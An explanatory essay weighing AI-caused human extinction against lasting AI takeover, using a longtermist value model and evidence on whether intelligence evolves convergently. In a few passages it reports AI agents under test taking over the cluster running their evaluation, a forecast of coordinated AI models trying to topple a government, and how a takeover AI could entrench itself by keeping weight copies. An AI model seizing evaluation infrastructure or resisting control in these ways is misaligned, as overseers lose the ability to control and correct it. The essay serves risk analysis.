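# How much evidence about evolutionary convergence should change the weighing of AI extinction against AI takeover

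## What are AI extinction, takeover and collapse, and why does a possible successor matter?

Researchers who study the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) worry about several kinds of catastrophe. AI systems might kill every human, or help someone else do it. They might take control of the world from humans and keep it. They might also help start a war that ends industrial society but leaves survivors. People often call all of these "existential risk" or simply "extinction", since each would end present-day civilisation.

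The worlds left behind would be very different, though. If every human died and the machines stopped as well, Earth would stay habitable for hundreds of millions of years, and descendants of the surviving animals might evolve high intelligence and build a civilisation. An AI that had taken over the planet and lasted would probably prevent this. How much worse one catastrophe is than another therefore depends partly on whether intelligence, social life and technology tend to evolve repeatedly or arose on Earth by luck.

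### Four outcomes

In *extinction without a successor AI*, every human dies and no AI system survives that can maintain itself and expand. AI could still be the cause. A terrorist might use an AI model to design a pathogen, or AI systems might kill everyone and then fail once nobody remained to run the power stations. Which other species die also matters a great deal. A pathogen that infects only humans would leave apes, elephants and crows roughly as they are now. A catastrophe that wrecked the climate could kill most complex life, and any new intelligence would then have to evolve from much simpler creatures. Harling (2020) argued in *X-risks to all life v. to humans* that this difference could change how people divide their resources among risks, because the fate of other species affects the chance that intelligent life evolves again.

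*AI takeover* means that AI systems gain lasting control of the future, whether or not humans survive. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper from a research group on the transition to advanced AI, gives the example of a misaligned AI (one whose goals conflict with what people want) that strips humanity of power but conserves *Homo sapiens* as people conserve giant pandas. According to 80,000 Hours' *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano sees a risk that, as early as 2027, large numbers of AI models acting together outside human control will try to bring down a government, and might succeed. His main evidence is an incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing took over the computer cluster running their evaluation. The agents did not treat humans as obstacles or aim to take over fully, but the incident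 otherwise unfolded much as a takeover attempt would.

In a *collapse*, humanity loses industrial civilisation but some people live on. Even a disaster that killed 99 per cent of the population would leave about 80 million people, whose descendants could rebuild without a new species having to evolve.

| Outcome | Humans | Other complex life | Who could build the next civilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
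| Extinction without a successor AI that spares most animals | All dead | Mostly survives | A species descended from today's animals, or a civilisation from elsewhere |
| Extinction without a successor AI that also destroys most complex life | All dead | Mostly gone | A species descended from simple organisms, if time allows, or a civilisation from elsewhere |
| AI takeover | Dead, or alive without control | Depends on the AI | The AI itself |
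| Collapse | Some survive | Mostly survives | The survivors' descendants |

### What writers mean by "extinction"

In everyday speech, human extinction is the death of all humans, but some of the technical literature uses "extinction" differently. Riché (2025), in *Updating the importance of reducing the chance of a misaligned AI*, asks how much value the universe would lose if humanity never gave rise to a civilisation that spreads through space. Riché explains in a footnote that "extinction" covers all intelligent life on Earth, and that the post mostly treats it as the same thing as humanity never creating such a civilisation. If an AI killed every human and then settled other stars, that would not count as extinction in this sense, because intelligence from Earth would have carried on.

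Riché estimates, from partly speculative inputs, that reducing extinction risk is about 75 per cent less important than it would otherwise seem, because alien civilisations would use most of the abandoned resources similarly well. A reader with the everyday meaning of "extinction" in mind might mistakenly apply that discount to an AI that kills everyone. Riché's argument makes preventing that outcome more important, because a misaligned AI could do great harm by taking resources that aliens might have used well.

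The term "existential risk" has the same problem. The usual definition, which comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom and is repeated in the review article *Extinction of the human species*, covers threats to "Earth-originating intelligent life" or to its potential. But IEET's *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk* pointed out that Bostrom also wrote of dangers to humankind as a whole, and that the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk spoke of threats to "our entire species". Suppose that humans died out and the descendants of raccoons built a flourishing civilisation. That would be an existential catastrophe under the species definition, but arguably not under the usual one. Forethought accepts this consequence and calls human extinction neither necessary nor sufficient for an existential catastrophe.

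### Convergence and contingency

Biologists use *convergence* for the independent evolution of similar traits in separate lineages. An article on Big Think gives the example of sea turtles. When climate and habitat changed, turtles that ate seagrass died out in some areas. When the old conditions returned, other turtles evolved much the same traits, including long paddle-like limbs and flat crushing jaws. Convergence happens through ordinary natural selection. Mutations arise at random, but the helpful ones spread and most of the others disappear. The Genetic Literacy Project's *If humans never evolved, would Earth still have intelligent life?* (2019) explains that even completely unrelated species can therefore end up with the same solution to a problem.

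A trait that has appeared many times will probably appear again if the right conditions return. How much the repetition proves depends on where each lineage started. The seagrass eaters all began as sea turtles and already had most of the body they needed, so their history is weak evidence of what a very different animal could become. Similar traits in distant relatives are stronger evidence.

*Contingency* is the dependence of an outcome on chance events. The standard example is the asteroid that ended the age of the dinosaurs. If it had missed, mammals might have stayed small and marginal, and nothing like a human might ever have evolved. Lecture slides by Brownlee (2009) on the prospects for life elsewhere describe the major mass extinctions as chance events that greatly influenced the path from "sludge-life to people". *Futures sustainability* (Tonn, 2007) cites the palaeontologist Stephen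 Jay Gould for the view that intelligent life on Earth was random and rather unlikely, and that it might well not appear if history ran again from slightly different starting conditions.

The two ideas are partly compatible. Almost nobody expects *Homo sapiens* to evolve twice, but the particular species hardly matters for replacing humanity. The dispute is about whether *any* animal would acquire the abilities that a technological civilisation needs. The asteroid shows that chance can decide which group of animals gets the opportunity, but not that the opportunity would have gone unused if the asteroid had missed.

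### Why the far future dominates the comparison

The possibility of a successor matters most to people who accept *longtermism*. Forethought defines the strong version as the view that today's most important decisions matter most for their effect on the long-term future. The reasoning is roughly that a life counts for as much in a million years as it does now. Earth should support complex life for hundreds of millions more years, and a civilisation that learned to travel between the stars could outlast Earth and use the resources of many other star systems. The beings who might live in such a future vastly outnumber the eight billion people alive today. On this view, if an event decides whether that future happens, or who shapes it, those consequences outweigh even appalling harm today.

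An engineered pandemic and an AI takeover that each killed everybody would be equally bad for everyone alive today, who would not benefit if another intelligent species evolved fifty million years later. Over the whole future, the two may differ greatly, because the pandemic would leave the planet open to successors and the takeover probably would not. Similarly, a collapse that kills 99 per cent of humanity is nearly as bad as extinction for the people alive at the time, but the long-run loss could be small if the survivors rebuild within thousands of years. These distinctions matter much less on moral views that give little weight to the far future.

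### Why a takeover closes the way to a successor

A new species can take humanity's place only while that place is empty. High intelligence would probably take millions of years to evolve, and the animals evolving it would need land, food and freedom from interference throughout. If humanity went extinct without a successor AI, no civilisation would stand in their way. After a lasting takeover, AI systems would already control the land and energy, and they could notice a potential rival long before it learned to make fire. They might tolerate clever animals, as with the pandas, but that would not give the animals control of the future.

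The philosopher William MacAskill explains why such control could last in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). Human regimes change partly because rulers die and their heirs want different things, but digital minds do not age. Whoever runs an AI can store copies of its weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned) in many places, so that no single accident destroys them all. They can also reload an original copy to check that later versions still pursue the same goals. New technology would also stop disrupting the established order once nothing important was left to invent. MacAskill's main example is a human power that uses AI to enforce a constitution for ever, but an AI acting for itself could use the same tools.

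Strong evidence for convergence therefore makes extinction look less bad, because the more likely another species is to build a civilisation, the less is lost if humans die and other animals survive. It doesn't change how good or bad an AI's use of the future would be, so takeover looks worse by comparison. Strong evidence for contingency narrows that gap, and could make extinction the worse of the two if an AI-run future had some value of its own.

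The forum essay *Not all x risk is the same* separates risks that kill only humans, risks that kill all life on Earth, and "unbounded" risks that spread through the universe and leave nothing of value anywhere. Using guesses about how long successors would take to appear and how good their civilisations would be, it puts the losses in the ratio 30:95:100, though its own inputs give 90 for the middle figure. The essay places most AI catastrophes among the unbounded risks. On that view, reducing their probability by one percentage point is about three times as important as the same reduction for a risk that kills only humans.

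That result assumes that an AI which takes over creates nothing of value. One reader objected that an AI would carry on some human thoughts and values, and so would be a better successor than many alternatives. MacAskill argues that an AI that disempowers or kills humanity will probably go on to build a growing civilisation, so anyone who calls takeover bad for the long term has to judge that this civilisation would be worse than a human one. He suspects that most readers will readily make that judgement, and it is reasonable for an AI whose goals conflict with human ones. It still needs its own defence, because it does not follow from the belief that some civilisation is better than none.

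The asymmetry also weakens if the AI is fragile. An AI that destroyed humanity and then broke down would leave no successor AI, and evolution could resume with whatever had survived. The forum essay puts the chance that an AI catastrophe would go beyond humanity close to 1, but Riché's worked examples assume only a 50 per cent chance that a misaligned AI would found a spacefaring civilisation.

### From Tonn's inequality to "who occupies our corner of the cosmos"

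Tonn, a political scientist at the University of Tennessee, set out the replacement question as a comparison of three probabilities. His concern was the survival of life from Earth, which must eventually settle somewhere outside the solar system because the ageing Sun will make Earth uninhabitable. He was answering critics who held that humans do so much damage that life would be better off without them. Let p₁ be the probability that humans avoid extinction and make the move to another system. Let p₂ be the probability that new intelligent life evolves if humans die out, and p₃ the probability that this new species then succeeds, given enough time. Human extinction would serve life on Earth better only if

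p₂ × p₃ > p₁.

If p₂ is smaller than p₁, the condition fails whatever p₃ is, since no probability exceeds 1. If p₂ is larger, the new species' chance of success must still be more than 1/p₂ times humanity's. If re-evolution had a 50% chance, for example, the new species would have to be more than twice as likely to succeed as humans. Tonn saw no good reason to expect that, because a new species could as easily turn out worse than humans as better. If both species have the same chance of success, the condition becomes p₂ > 1, which is impossible. Tonn concluded that humans should strive to survive, both for their own sake and for the sake of all life on Earth.

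The inequality shows which option is better but not by how much. The size of the loss is p₁ − p₂ × p₃, or p(1 − p₂) if both species have the same chance p of success. If re-evolution were 90 per cent likely, the loss from human extinction would be a tenth of what it would be with no prospect of a successor. A lasting AI takeover pushes p₂ close to zero, which raises the loss to nearly p. Tonn's comparison also makes the large assumption that success is equally valuable whoever achieves it.

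Alan Weisman's book *The World Without Us* (2007) proposed baboons as humanity's successors. Scientific American's *Who Might Replace Us?* reports the argument that baboons, like human ancestors, adapted to savannas as Africa's forests shrank. The article's other reason, that baboons have the largest brains of any primate except humans, is wrong, since chimpanzees and gorillas have larger ones. In a podcast episode introduced in *Paul Christiano on whether we should leave a helpful message* (Wiblin and Harris, 2019), Christiano discussed what humanity might leave for a later civilisation to find. The message could include advice on institutions and a warning about AI, but no hints that would speed up dangerous weapons. In Tonn's terms, this is an attempt to raise p₃. The message would be hard to find and understand, because anything on the surface soon ends up deep underground and the finders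 would share no language with the senders.

In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), a book for general readers, MacAskill treated the return of a technological species as possible but far from assured. By August 2025, in *Persistent Path-Dependence*, he thought it more likely than not, provided that most other mammals survived. He also gave alien civilisations a substantial chance of settling this region of space if no successor arose on Earth. He wrote that preventing human extinction mainly affects "who occupies our corner of the cosmos, rather than whether it gets occupied". He still considered prevention worthwhile if the replacements would not be much better than humans, but considerably less valuable than people usually suppose.

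MacAskill is more optimistic than Tonn about intelligence evolving again, partly because they consider different catastrophes. Tonn asked whether intelligence could evolve again from bacteria after the loss of humans and most animal species, with perhaps only several hundred million years available, and answered "very possibly not". MacAskill's estimate starts from a world that still has many mammals.

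## How can the badness of the three outcomes be compared in numbers?

Tonn's inequality contains only probabilities. Comparing extinction with takeover also requires assigning values to the outcomes, because an AI that takes over might last forever and still do nothing worthwhile with the future. The comparison has to account for aliens too.

Guthmann (2022), in *Formalizing Extinction Risk Reduction vs. Longtermism*, set out a simple starting point. Take the region of space that events on Earth could ever affect. Its expected value is

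P(survive) × value if humanity survives + P(die) × value if humanity dies.

Raising the chance of survival lowers the chance of extinction by the same amount, so the gain is that amount multiplied by the difference between the value of the future if humanity survives and its value if humanity goes extinct. Arguments for preventing extinction often treat the value after extinction as zero. If it were larger than the value after survival, preventing extinction would do harm on this measure.

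### The scale and the symbols

We can assign a value of 1 to the future if the catastrophe is avoided and 0 to an empty future. The 1 is an average over all the ways humanity might carry on, good and bad, rather than the value of a utopia. We count all the value created in the region humanity could reach, whoever creates it, and treat value as proportional to resources. Using numbers other than 0 and 1 for these two futures would change the individual values but not the ratio between two losses.

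| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| r | Replacement probability: the chance that another species on Earth builds a lasting civilisation after human extinction |
| s | The value of that species' future |
| a | The share of the resources within humanity's reach that aliens would settle if nobody from Earth did |
| x | The value of the aliens' use of those resources, where equally large resources in human hands would be worth 1 |
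| F | Fallback value: the expected value of what follows extinction without a successor AI |
| t | Takeover value: the expected value of a future run by AI |
| c | The chance that the survivors of a collapse rebuild |
| k | The value of the future if they do |

### The loss from extinction

After an extinction that leaves no AI behind, a successor species either builds a civilisation or does not. It does so with probability r, and its future is worth s, which contributes r·s. With probability 1 − r no such species appears. Aliens then settle a share a of the resources and make use of it at value x, which contributes (1 − r)·a·x. Adding the two gives

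F = r·s + (1 − r)·a·x.

Extinction replaces a future worth 1 with one worth F, so the loss is 1 − F.

Suppose new evidence raises r and changes nothing else. The first term grows in proportion to s, and the second shrinks in proportion to a·x because a successor from Earth would take resources that aliens might have settled. F therefore changes with r at the rate s − a·x.

The effect of the evolutionary evidence depends on this rate. Suppose s and x are both 1 and the evidence raises r from 0.1 to 0.6. If aliens would settle only 5 per cent of the region, F rises by 0.475. If they would settle 90 per cent, F rises by only 0.05, because they would probably have used the resources anyway. If a·x were larger than s, a higher r would make extinction worse, because the successor would keep out aliens who would have done better.

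### The loss from takeover and the break-even rule

A takeover replaces a future worth 1 with one worth t, so the loss is 1 − t. Extinction is the worse outcome when 1 − F is greater than 1 − t, which is the same as

t > F.

Extinction is thus worse than takeover only if the AI would make better use of the future than whatever would otherwise follow humanity, so it isn't enough to show that an AI-run future would have some value.

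t measures the value of the AI-run future relative to the human future it replaces, and it is easy to underestimate t by comparing the AI-run future with the best possible future instead. MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, gives the value 1 to a future so good that humanity has only a one in ten thousand chance of exceeding it. He expects the actual future, if humanity avoids catastrophe, to be less than a tenth as good. Suppose the human future is worth 0.1 on his scale and the AI-run future is worth 0.05. The AI-run future is then only a twentieth as good as the future he values at 1, but half as good as the human future, so t is 0.5.

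Where a scale puts zero can also cause confusion. In a supplement to *Better Futures*, MacAskill and the economist Philip Trammell define value as the difference that intelligent life from Earth makes to the universe. On their scale, an AI that fills space with worthless structures scores about zero if there are no aliens, and far below zero if aliens would have used the same resources well. On the scale used here, that AI has t = 0 in both cases, and F accounts for the aliens. On both scales, this takeover is worse than extinction by F.

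### A case built on MacAskill's estimates

In 2025, MacAskill held that a technological species would probably return if most other mammals survived. This implies an r above 0.5, so using 0.5 is slightly cautious. The "substantial chance" he gave to aliens was around 50 per cent. A 50 per cent chance that they settle the whole region gives an expected share of 0.5, so a is also 0.5.

For s and x, MacAskill considers a principle of indifference. Someone who doubts that anybody can predict the values of distant civilisations might rate them all equally in expectation, which makes s and x both 1. Then

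F = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.75.

Extinction loses 0.25. This is consistent with MacAskill's essay for Forethought, which gives "75% lower" as an example of how much replacement civilisations could reduce the value of preventing extinction. If t is 0, a takeover loses 1, four times as much. Cutting the probability of extinction by one percentage point would then gain 0.0025, and cutting the probability of takeover by the same amount would gain 0.01.

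The factor of four depends on applying the principle of indifference to successors and aliens but not to the AI. A consistent sceptic would apply it to the AI as well, which makes t equal to 1 and the loss from takeover zero. MacAskill himself notes that someone who thinks it hopeless to predict the value of future civilisations has no long-term reason to prevent a takeover. He also suspects that most readers rate aliens and other species below humans, as they do AI. If successors and aliens were each half as good as humans, F would fall to 0.375. The loss from extinction would then be 0.625, and a takeover that led to a future of no value would be only 1.6 times as bad as extinction.

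Setting t at 0 also assumes that the AI keeps aliens out completely. MacAskill considers that plausible, but the supplement makes the milder assumption that civilisations that meet in space split the disputed resources evenly. If a is 0.5, aliens would hold a quarter of the region. That quarter is worth 0.25 even if everything the AI does is worthless, so takeover would lose 0.75, three times as much as extinction.

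A commenter on the forum post *Alien colonization of Earth's impact the the relative importance* reached a similar ratio without assuming any successor on Earth. The commenter used estimates by the researcher Lukas Finnveden that aliens would settle about 70 per cent of the space in question and 30 per cent would stay empty. If aliens are as good as humans and the AI is worthless, preventing a takeover is then about three times as good as preventing extinction. The formula gives the same result, since with r at 0 and a at 0.7, extinction loses 0.3 and takeover loses 1. The commenter added that the ratio falls if aliens are worth less than humans or the AI is worth something, and rises if the AI's future is worse than nothing. At t = −0.5, for instance, the ratio would be five.

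MacAskill also qualifies his r in a footnote, warning that the most likely ways for intelligent life on Earth to end would seriously threaten the planet's long-term habitability. The r in the formula therefore has to be an average over the kinds of extinction that might happen. If half of them spared most mammals (r = 0.5) and half left only a 5 per cent chance of a successor (r = 0.05), the average would be 0.275. F would then be about 0.64, and extinction would lose 0.36 instead of 0.25.

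In a reply to *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?* (Hutchinson, 2026), MacAskill put the chance of an event by 2100 that stops Earth-originating life from ever spreading to the stars at below 1 per cent. That figure cannot be used for 1 − r, because it combines the chance that a catastrophe happens with the chance that nothing replaces humanity afterwards, and so could be tiny just because extinction is unlikely.

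### A case in which intelligence was a fluke

Suppose instead that technological intelligence arose on Earth by luck and is rare everywhere. Let r be 0.02 and a be 0.05, and keep s and x at 1. Then

F = 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.05 = 0.069.

Extinction now loses about 0.93, nearly as much as a worthless takeover. The values are illustrative, but any similarly small pair gives much the same result.

Which catastrophe is worse can also depend on the case. If an AI-run future is 40 per cent as good as the human one (t = 0.4), takeover loses 0.6. On MacAskill's figures, this is more than twice the loss from extinction, but in the contingency case extinction is much worse. The two cases rank the catastrophes differently for every t between about 0.07 and 0.75. Takeover is worse in both cases below that range and extinction is worse in both above it, so outside the range the evidence affects only the size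 of the gap.

### The loss from collapse

After a collapse the survivors rebuild with probability c, and the future they reach is worth k. If they never rebuild, the model assumes that they eventually die out and leave the fallback value F. The loss is

1 − [c·k + (1 − c)·F].

This equals c·(1 − k) + (1 − c)·(1 − F). The first term is the chance that recovery succeeds, multiplied by the loss that remains even then. MacAskill gives reasons to expect some remaining loss. A catastrophe could destroy existing democracies, and the culture that followed might be less trusting and less open-minded about morality. The second term is the chance that recovery fails, multiplied by the loss from extinction.

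With c and k both at 0.9, the first part is 0.09. The second part is 0.025 on MacAskill's figures and about 0.093 in the contingency case.

| Case | F | Loss from extinction | Loss from takeover if t = 0 | Loss from collapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MacAskill's estimates (r = 0.5, a = 0.5) | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.12 |
| Contingency (r = 0.02, a = 0.05) | 0.07 | 0.93 | 1 | 0.18 |

The evidence about evolution matters much less for collapse than for extinction, because a successor is needed only if the survivors fail to rebuild. The loss from collapse minus the loss from extinction is c·(F − k), so collapse is worse than extinction if k is below F. On MacAskill's figures, that would happen if the rebuilt civilisation were less than three-quarters as good as today's prospects. Few people would call a disaster with survivors worse than one without, but the result holds only for the long-run scale,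 which leaves out the harm to the victims.

### Simplifications

The model covers one catastrophe at a time, but humanity could avoid a pandemic and still lose control to AI a decade later. If that later risk were 20 per cent and the AI-run future worthless, the future saved by stopping the pandemic would be worth 0.8 times as much as the future saved by stopping the takeover. Assigning both a value of 1 ignores this difference and so slightly overstates the loss from extinction.

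Like humanity, a successor might establish a civilisation and then destroy it, perhaps with an AI of its own, and s has to account for that possibility. The human future worth 1 already includes the risk of later disasters, so only the successor's risk relative to humanity's matters. If a successor were just as likely as humans to survive such dangers, s could stay at 1. If it were half as likely, and its failures left nothing of value, s would be 0.5 and F on MacAskill's figures would fall from 0.75 to 0.5.

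Worlds in which somebody prevents a catastrophe may also be worse than average. MacAskill and Trammell imagine that the world is equally likely to be well run or badly run. The well-run world has a 2 per cent risk of catastrophe and a future worth 19 per cent of the best feasible one. The badly run world has a 38 per cent risk and a future worth 1 per cent. The average future is worth 10 per cent, but 95 per cent of the catastrophes that could be prevented occur in the badly run world, so the average rescued future is worth only 1.9 per cent. Aliens with an average future of 10 per cent would then be more than five times as good as the humans they replaced, and x would be above 5. MacAskill and Trammell invented the numbers to show the mechanism, and they admit that some considerations point the other way. Still, the example shows that setting x at 1 is a stronger assumption than it looks.

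The losses measure only what an action achieves by changing the chance of a catastrophe. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* adds a second term for changes in the value of the future when no catastrophe happens. Its example is a world government that cuts the risk of extinction by bioterrorism from 1 per cent to zero but makes the future 5 per cent less valuable. If nothing would follow extinction, the plan adds 0.01 by preventing extinction and subtracts 0.05 by making the future less valuable. If F is 0.75, it adds only 0.0025 and still subtracts 0.05.

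The calculation also doesn't discount later lives. Almost any discount would remove successors from it. At a rate of one part in a million per year, a civilisation that arose in 50 million years would count for practically nothing.

Finally, r and a are uncertain and probably correlated, since whatever makes intelligence likely to evolve again on Earth may also make it likely on other planets. Suppose there is a 50% chance that intelligence evolves easily, with r and a both 0.9, and a 50% chance that it doesn't, with both 0.1. Then r and a each average 0.5, as in MacAskill's case, but F is 0.99 in the first case and 0.19 in the second, so it averages 0.59 instead of 0.75. Extinction therefore loses 0.41 instead of 0.25, because aliens are most likely to be missing when a successor is least likely to evolve on Earth.

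## Has high intelligence evolved more than once?

Whether r is nearer 0.02 or 0.5 depends partly on how readily animals evolve high intelligence. Biologists have some evidence about this because they can look for other lineages that became good at solving problems without inheriting the ability from an ancestor shared with humans.

### Gould and Conway Morris

Stephen Jay Gould argued for contingency in *Wonderful Life* (1989) by imagining the history of life rewound like a tape and played again. *Contingency and determinism in evolution* (Blount, Lenski and Losos, 2018) quotes his doubt that "anything like Homo sapiens would ever evolve again", even in a million replays.

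Gould's evidence came from the Burgess Shale, a Canadian rock formation that preserves strange animals from the Cambrian period, about 511 million years ago. Most of their body plans later disappeared, and Gould saw no sign that the survivors were better designed. *Replaying the tape of life in the twenty-first century* gives his example of *Pikaia*, a small early relative of the vertebrates. If conditions had been slightly different, *Pikaia* might have died out, and unfamiliar animals would have replaced fish, reptiles, birds and mammals.

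According to Natural History magazine, Simon Conway Morris, a Cambridge palaeontologist, made his name studying the same fossils but reached the opposite conclusion. *Ecology drives the degree of convergence in the gene expression* summarises his argument that Earth offers a limited number of ways to live, each with a limited number of workable engineering solutions, so separate lineages keep arriving at the same ones. He compared evolution to a drop of water that gravity pulls along a predictable path to the ocean.

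Conway Morris's book *Life's Solution* (reviewed in Christianity Today's *Everything That Rises Must Converge*, 2004) is subtitled "Inevitable Humans in a Lonely Universe". He thought that intelligence was close to inevitable once a planet had complex life, but that life itself might rarely begin. If he was right about both, r is high and a, the share of resources that aliens would settle, is low, so the two numbers need not rise and fall together.

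Gould asked what would happen if evolution were rerun from more than 500 million years ago. After human extinction, evolution would instead continue from whichever animals survived. So even if Gould is right that life could have evolved very differently from the Cambrian onward, the descendants of today's apes or crows could still be likely to become more intelligent.

### Which repetitions count as evidence

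According to Big Think, Conway Morris points to crows that use tools, dolphins that solve problems and octopuses that escape from enclosures as signs that intelligence has emerged several times. The philosopher Rachell Powell, of Boston University, agrees that such repetitions can serve as natural experiments. If several lineages reached the same result from different starting points, it probably does not depend on the details of any one history. But Powell argues that Gould's critics have lumped together repetitions with quite different causes. A book proposal on the John Templeton Foundation's website likewise criticises them for not separating convergence from parallelism, in which lineages that were already alike evolve the same trait. The boundary is blurred, and Blount and colleagues count both as convergence.

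The Aldabra rail, another of Big Think's examples, is an even narrower case than the seagrass-eating turtles. White-throated rails from Madagascar twice settled on Aldabra, an atoll with no predators, and both times their descendants lost the ability to fly. Both groups descended from the same species, so the repetition is weak evidence about other animals.

Tool use in crows raises the same difficulty. Giri and Garcia‐Pelegrin (2025), in *Opportunistic Tool Use by Two Unexpected Corvid Species*, describe Sunda crows and house crows at Singapore Zoo that used a hooked stick to pull food out of closed containers. Nobody had documented tool use in Sunda crows before. Giri and Garcia‐Pelegrin suspect that the whole crow family inherited the necessary mental ability, and that a species uses it when it needs to. If so, Sunda crows should not be counted as a separate origin of tool use, and even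 a dozen tool-using crow species would be evidence of a single origin.

Suppose, for illustration, that a second intelligent lineage is four times as likely to appear if intelligence evolves easily as if it evolves only by luck. Someone who started at even odds and then learned of a second lineage should be 80 per cent confident that intelligence evolves easily. A third, equally informative lineage that evolved intelligence independently would raise this to 94 per cent. If the third lineage had inherited its intelligence from the second, the figure should stay at 80 per cent.

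Blount and colleagues found broad evidence, from laboratory experiments and from nature, that closely related populations often evolve the same response to the same conditions, but that different outcomes become more likely as their histories diverge. Convergence between distant lineages is therefore more surprising and more informative. Woodpeckers and the aye-aye, a lemur from Madagascar, both find and dig out grubs in dead wood, but a woodpecker uses its beak and the aye-aye uses its teeth and a long thin finger.

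The same pattern is encouraging for successors on Earth. If an ape species survived human extinction, it would start close to where human ancestors started, so evidence from close relatives would bear on r. That evidence has almost no bearing on a, since aliens would share none of this inheritance.

Powell raises a further objection in *Rachell Powell on Evolutionary Convergence, Morality, and Mind* (2026), an interview on the physicist Sean Carroll's podcast Mindscape. People tend to treat an animal's features as a package, which Powell calls the "bundling fallacy". The film *Arrival*, for example, gives advanced intelligence to creatures with the body plan of an octopus or squid, as though the two went together. Some of an animal's features may evolve repeatedly while others were accidents, so each needs its own evidence.

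A loose enough definition of intelligence also makes convergence trivial. A review from the National Center for Science Education discusses the plant biologist Anthony Trewavas, who defines intelligence as "adaptively variable behavior". Plants, and perhaps all living things, meet that definition. A more useful test for a possible successor is whether an animal can remember particular events, plan ahead, solve unfamiliar problems and anticipate what others will do.

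### A direct test with bacteria

The biologist Richard Lenski has carried out Gould's replay on a small scale, which Gould thought nobody could ever do. In 1988 Lenski founded twelve populations of the bacterium *E. coli* from the same ancestor, and he has kept them in identical conditions since. The bacteria live on glucose. Their flasks also contain citrate, but *E. coli* normally cannot grow on it when oxygen is present.

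After about 31,500 generations, one population evolved the ability to grow on citrate. Blount and colleagues report that it was still the only one after more than 65,000 generations. Two explanations were plausible. The ability might need a single, extremely rare mutation, which could have occurred in any population at any time, or it might need several mutations in succession, with the earlier ones making the last one possible or useful.

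Lenski's team could tell these explanations apart because they had frozen samples of the bacteria throughout the experiment. They thawed samples from different points in the successful population's history and let each evolve again. If the ability depended only on one rare mutation, early and late samples should have been equally likely to evolve it, but the later samples did so more readily. Earlier mutations had made the ability easier to evolve, and the other eleven populations had accumulated different mutations.

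Citrate was in all twelve flasks from the beginning, but eleven of the populations never evolved the ability to eat it. An empty niche for a technological species might also stay empty.

The twelve populations were also alike in some ways. Across many experiments of this kind, Blount and colleagues found that populations in the same conditions tend to improve in similar ways overall, but differ more in their particular traits and still more in their genes. So gradual improvements are often repeatable, while a new ability that needs several lucky mutations may not be. We can't tell from the bacteria whether high intelligence is more like a gradual improvement or more like that kind of new ability.

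The experiment was also short by the standards of animal evolution. Its 65,000 generations would take roughly 1.6 million years in apes with a generation of about 25 years. Successors could have hundreds of times as long, and many species would be evolving at once in varied habitats, whereas the experiment used twelve populations in identical flasks.

### What other animals can do

| Animals | Last shared an ancestor with humans | Examples of what they do | What they and humans inherited |
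|---|---|---|---|
| Great apes | Roughly 6 to 15 million years ago | Make tools and solve unfamiliar problems | Hands, a large primate brain and most of the same genes |
| Dolphins and elephants | Roughly 90 to 100 million years ago | Some recognise themselves in mirrors | The mammalian neocortex |
| Crows and parrots | About 320 million years ago | Plan, use tools and protect food from thieves | The basic vertebrate forebrain, without a neocortex |
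| Octopuses and cuttlefish | More than 550 million years ago | Open jars and remember how they learned something | Neurons, but a very different brain |

Apes have the longest research record. *Development of cognition in corvids* (Miller, Claisse and colleagues, 2026) names three landmarks. Wolfgang Köhler studied how chimpanzees solve problems, for example by stacking boxes to reach fruit. Jane Goodall watched wild chimpanzees make and use tools, and David Premack and Guy Woodruff investigated whether a chimpanzee understands what somebody else is trying to do. These findings ended several claims about human uniqueness. But they are weak evidence that high intelligence evolved more than once, because humans and chimpanzees probably inherited much of this ability from a common ancestor.

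Dolphins and elephants evolved large brains separately from apes, though all three groups started with a mammal's brain. The best-known experiments concern self-recognition. Diana Reiss and Lori Marino marked two captive bottlenose dolphins where they could see the marks only in a mirror, and both used the mirror to inspect them. Reiss, Joshua Plotnik and Frans de Waal later ran a similar test on three Asian elephants, one of which repeatedly touched a mark on her head. Self-recognition is uncommon, but it falls short of planning or inventing, and the two studies tested only five animals.

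The evidence from birds is much stronger. *Time in mind*, a review of research on how animals perceive and remember time, compares the crow family with great apes and finds similar abilities in memory for particular events, flexible planning and complex social thinking. Both groups have to manage complicated relationships and find food that varies with place and season, which may be why they evolved similar abilities.

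Californian scrub-jays, members of the crow family, give an example of the social thinking. They hide food for later, and other birds steal it. *Dimensions of corvid consciousness* describes an experiment by Nathan Emery and Nicola Clayton in which jays that had stolen food moved their own stores after another bird had watched them hide it, but jays that had never stolen did not. A fixed reflex would not depend on experience like this. The jays may have drawn on their own thefts to anticipate what the watcher would do, although learning a simpler rule could produce the same behaviour.

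Parrots are only distantly related to crows but have comparable abilities. *Exploring the drivers of inter- and intraspecific differences in prosociality* reviews tests in which Goffin's cockatoos gave a partner the tool it needed to reach food, and African grey parrots passed a partner tokens that it could exchange for food. Blue-headed macaws did not pass tokens, so behavior varies a good deal even within a large-brained group. *Evolutionary Trajectories of Consciousness* reports that crows and parrots match chimpanzees on many tasks, although their brains weigh 1 to 25 grams and a chimpanzee's weighs about 400 grams.

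Octopuses and cuttlefish are the most distant case. Quanta Magazine's *Intelligence Evolved at Least Twice in Vertebrate Animals* (2025) mentions octopuses that escaped from aquarium tanks, unscrewed jars and carried shells as shields. These stories suggest intelligence, but it is hard to know how much trial and error lay behind them. *Time in mind* describes controlled tests in which researchers taught cuttlefish that the same cue meant different things in different settings. After a delay, the researchers presented identical cues, so an animal could choose correctly only by recalling where and how it had learned the rule. The cuttlefish succeeded, even though they have no hippocampus, which supports this kind of memory in mammals.

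The strength of this evidence for convergence depends on which animals researchers have chosen to study. Harrington, Biondi and Lambert (2025), in *Rethinking raptors*, point out that most knowledge of bird intelligence still comes from parrots and crows. Scientists picked these birds partly because they already looked clever. To estimate well how easily intelligence evolves, we would also need to know how many lineages had similar opportunities but did not evolve high intelligence, and nobody has counted them.

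### Did birds and mammals build their brains separately?

The common ancestor of birds and mammals was a lizard-like animal that was probably much less intelligent than a crow or an ape. If so, high intelligence evolved at least twice among vertebrates. It is less clear how much of the necessary brain circuitry the two groups inherited from that ancestor.

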